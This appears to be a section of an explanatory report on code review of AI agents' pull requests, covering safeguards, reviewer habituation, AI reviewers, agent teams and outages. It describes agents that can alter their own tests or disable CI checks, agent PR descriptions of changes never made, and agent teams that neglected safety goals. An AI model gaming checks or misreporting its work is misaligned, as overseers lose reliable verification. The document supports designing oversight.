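Lopopolo's team, where human review is optional, comes closest to reading no code. Its engineers set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. Few checks can block a merge, and the team often deals with intermittent test failures in a later run. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team with lower output, but that his team can correct mistakes easily and would lose a lot of time by waiting. That reasoning also depends on who a mistake would harm. The product's users were mostly colleagues, whereas a mistake in a shop's software can overcharge customers.

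Human attention still limited the team after it stopped reading the code. As output grew, the bottleneck became the time people had to test the product, so the team gave the agents ways to operate the application and read its logs.

Elsewhere at OpenAI, Codex reviews every internal pull request, according to the company's account of one of its talks. The account doesn't include how many of them a person also reads. Anthropic shipped the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code, though no one claimed to have read all of the Rust code. Outside the AI labs, the engineer Charity Majors found that some readers had taken one of her essays as advice to abandon code review. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) denies that she has abandoned review or recommends doing so.

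### What each approach depends on

The less code people read, the more they depend on other safeguards:

| Safeguard | People read every change | People read risky changes | People read no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements stated by people | The reviewer compares the code with them | They also define what counts as risky | They are the only standard for judging behaviour |
| Tests the coding agent can't alter | The reviewer may notice a weakened test | Any edit to these tests goes to a person | Without them, the agent can change its own standard |
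| All earlier tests run at every merge | Catches what the reviewer misses | Main check on unread changes | A failure has to block the merge |
| Search for existing equivalents | Needed, because the reviewer sees only changed lines | Needed for every change | Needed, with a person deciding what should stay separate |
| Named owner who can explain the change | Usually the author | At least one for each risky area | Can explain behaviour, but not how the code produces it |
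| Ability to stop or revert | Backup | Important for unread changes | Main protection after release |

A person has to state the requirements because neither people nor agents can recognise when code breaks a rule they don't know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions with planted bugs. Some of these functions broke only an industry convention, such as one that calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year. The reviewers detected between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five functions, so the range matters more than any average.

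The shop could protect its tests by keeping them where the coding agent can't write and having continuous integration run that copy. The continuous integration settings need the same protection, or an agent could switch the tests off. Some tests will still have to change. When the owner applies the free-delivery threshold after discounts, an old test that expects free delivery on €60 of goods with a €15 discount will fail, and a person should approve the correction. This takes a minute and draws the person's attention to the changed rule. They will also see if the same pull request deletes the test for reprinted invoices.

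The tests also need to run on the combined code, because two changes that each pass on their own can still fail once they are merged. One agent might make `delivery_fee` require the order's date while another adds a call to it without a date. If that failure gets into the shared code, later agents are unlikely to fix it unless someone points it out.

Reading all 670 lines won't show a reviewer that they repeat code elsewhere in the codebase. Before each merge, a separate agent could search for existing code that does the same thing, and the owner could then decide which duplicates to combine.

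Reverting needs preparation as well. The shop can restore yesterday's code in minutes, but that won't refund customers it has overcharged or recall emails it has sent. Releasing a change to a few customers first limits the damage.

### Does it help to make somebody explain the change?

Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. Before approving one, they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations, and they valued a clear statement of who owned the change. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers may act differently when many changes are waiting.

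Some older evidence suggests that explaining a change helps its author find mistakes. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors added notes to guide the reviewers, who found hardly any defects in those changes. Analysts read 300 of these reviews to check whether the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves, and found that reviewers still argued with the notes and looked for problems elsewhere. The analysts concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes.

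A team loses that benefit if the agent writes the explanation, which may also be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including descriptions of changes the agent never made. These pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge.

Reviewers could also be asked to explain a change, though there is less evidence for this idea. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* describes psychology research in which people overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines, and suggests that the same could happen with code. Having to explain a change might reveal such a gap before the change is merged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses similar rules, such as requiring a reason based on evidence before anyone accepts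 a high-risk change. The experiment it cites had 199 participants but didn't involve code review. The paper also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text, and that such a rule could backfire if they still face an impossible deadline. A short conversation with the owner about a few risky changes would be harder to fake than a compulsory text box on every change.

### Are reviewers keeping up?

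The data on review times conflict. Faros AI, which sells measurements of developers' work, compared 22,000 developers during their organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that median time in review rose by 441.5% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests consistently took less time to merge than human ones, although the overall difference was negligible.

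These findings can both be true if agents' code changes merge slightly faster than people's, but the growing number of changes slows all merges down. Faros had no comparison group, so something else that changed in those organisations could also explain the rise.

Unreviewed merges of agents' code have become rarer in open source. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests on GitHub received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. The quality of that review is harder to judge. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. If that developer counts as independent, agents' pull requests get independent review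 more often than human ones; if not, they get it less often. The developer didn't write the code and so can look at it with fresh eyes, but may also be eager to see their own request finished.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell.

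Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had a growing backlog and were inspecting less. Their best evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer problems comment less and approve more. The agents were updated that year, which may have improved their code, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. A longer gap doesn't necessarily mean slower reading either, because the pull request may have been waiting to be read.

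None of these studies measured how many faults reviewers missed. Among Latif and colleagues' respondents, 99.1% had accepted AI code that was later found to have a subtle bug, but nearly every programmer has done the same with human code. A company could measure how many faults its reviewers miss by planting known faults in agents' pull requests, varying how many changes each reviewer receives in a day, and counting how many of the faults they catch before anything is merged.

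### Can AI reviewers take over?

AI reviewers find some faults with little effort, but they also give people more to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Pull requests from people rose briefly and then fell below the level in comparison projects, while those from bots kept rising.

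Much of the advice is also unhelpful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a much smaller share than they adopted from people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's size and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. Developers may reject correct suggestions because they lack time, so the 16.6% isn't an accuracy rate.

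How many problems AI reviewers catch depends heavily on the test. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites one benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems in code and four tools together found 41.5%, and another in which the best tool scored 73% to 77%. Its own experiment tested three AI reviewers on changes to the files that give agents standing instructions for a project. Even with access to the whole repository, they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did best at spotting out-of-date instructions, which they could check against the code. A mistake in one of these files can affect every later change, so even a team that reads very little should read edits to them.

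If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may misread a requirement the same way both times, so its approval is weak evidence that the code meets the requirement.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Splitting work among agents can leave nobody checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

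A more capable model doesn't always make a team of agents safer. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

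The researchers looked for diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used another model to read the agents' transcripts from the sepsis task. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they discovered it, they were less likely to try to fix it, since the fault was often outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. In the news task, this link was clear for only one model.

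Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for dangers in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one coding agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to edit any file.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the experiment measured a choice between conflicting goals, not duplicated code or regressions. But a shop could easily have the same gap. One agent might write the discount, another the delivery fee and a third the invoice, each correctly, without any of them testing a complete order through all three. A lead agent could run that test, but a person should still decide what the shop does when its goals conflict, because the lead can only enforce a priority that somebody has set.

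### Outages and new rules

Press reports have linked several large outages to AI, though few have established the cause. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. CNBC reported that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. The Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

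Amazon denies introducing any such approval rule. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company says it has since updated its internal guidance. The deleted reference suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected AI, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the outages. In a similar earlier dispute, GeekWire reports, Amazon blamed a December 2025 disruption to one of its cloud services on incorrectly configured access rights, not on its coding agent Kiro.

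In November 2026, failures at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration disrupted offices and grounded flights. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither has been linked to AI, and that in both cases existing safeguards missed a problem caused by a routine change. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* Microsoft's explanation that a fix released in July contained a bug that appeared only under a certain kind of load.

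AI had an indirect role in other failures that week. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked outages at several banks and the National Security Agency to badly applied patches for flaws found by AI. It isn't clear whether people or agents wrote the patches. One executive told Forlini that whoever approves such a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A security specialist said staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws quickly.

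*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Without an investigation of each outage, we can't tell whether the same changes would have failed if people had written them.

Bun's nineteen regressions are much smaller failures with better evidence, because Sumner traced some of them to specific faults in the agents' translation.

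Some new rules respond to the volume of changes rather than to a particular failure. Open-source projects can now limit how many pull requests outsiders can have open at once, or turn pull requests off. Zed, which makes a code editor, turned them off for its tool Delta, where developers review changes inside their conversations with agents. By mid-September, 33 people had committed 570 changes that way.
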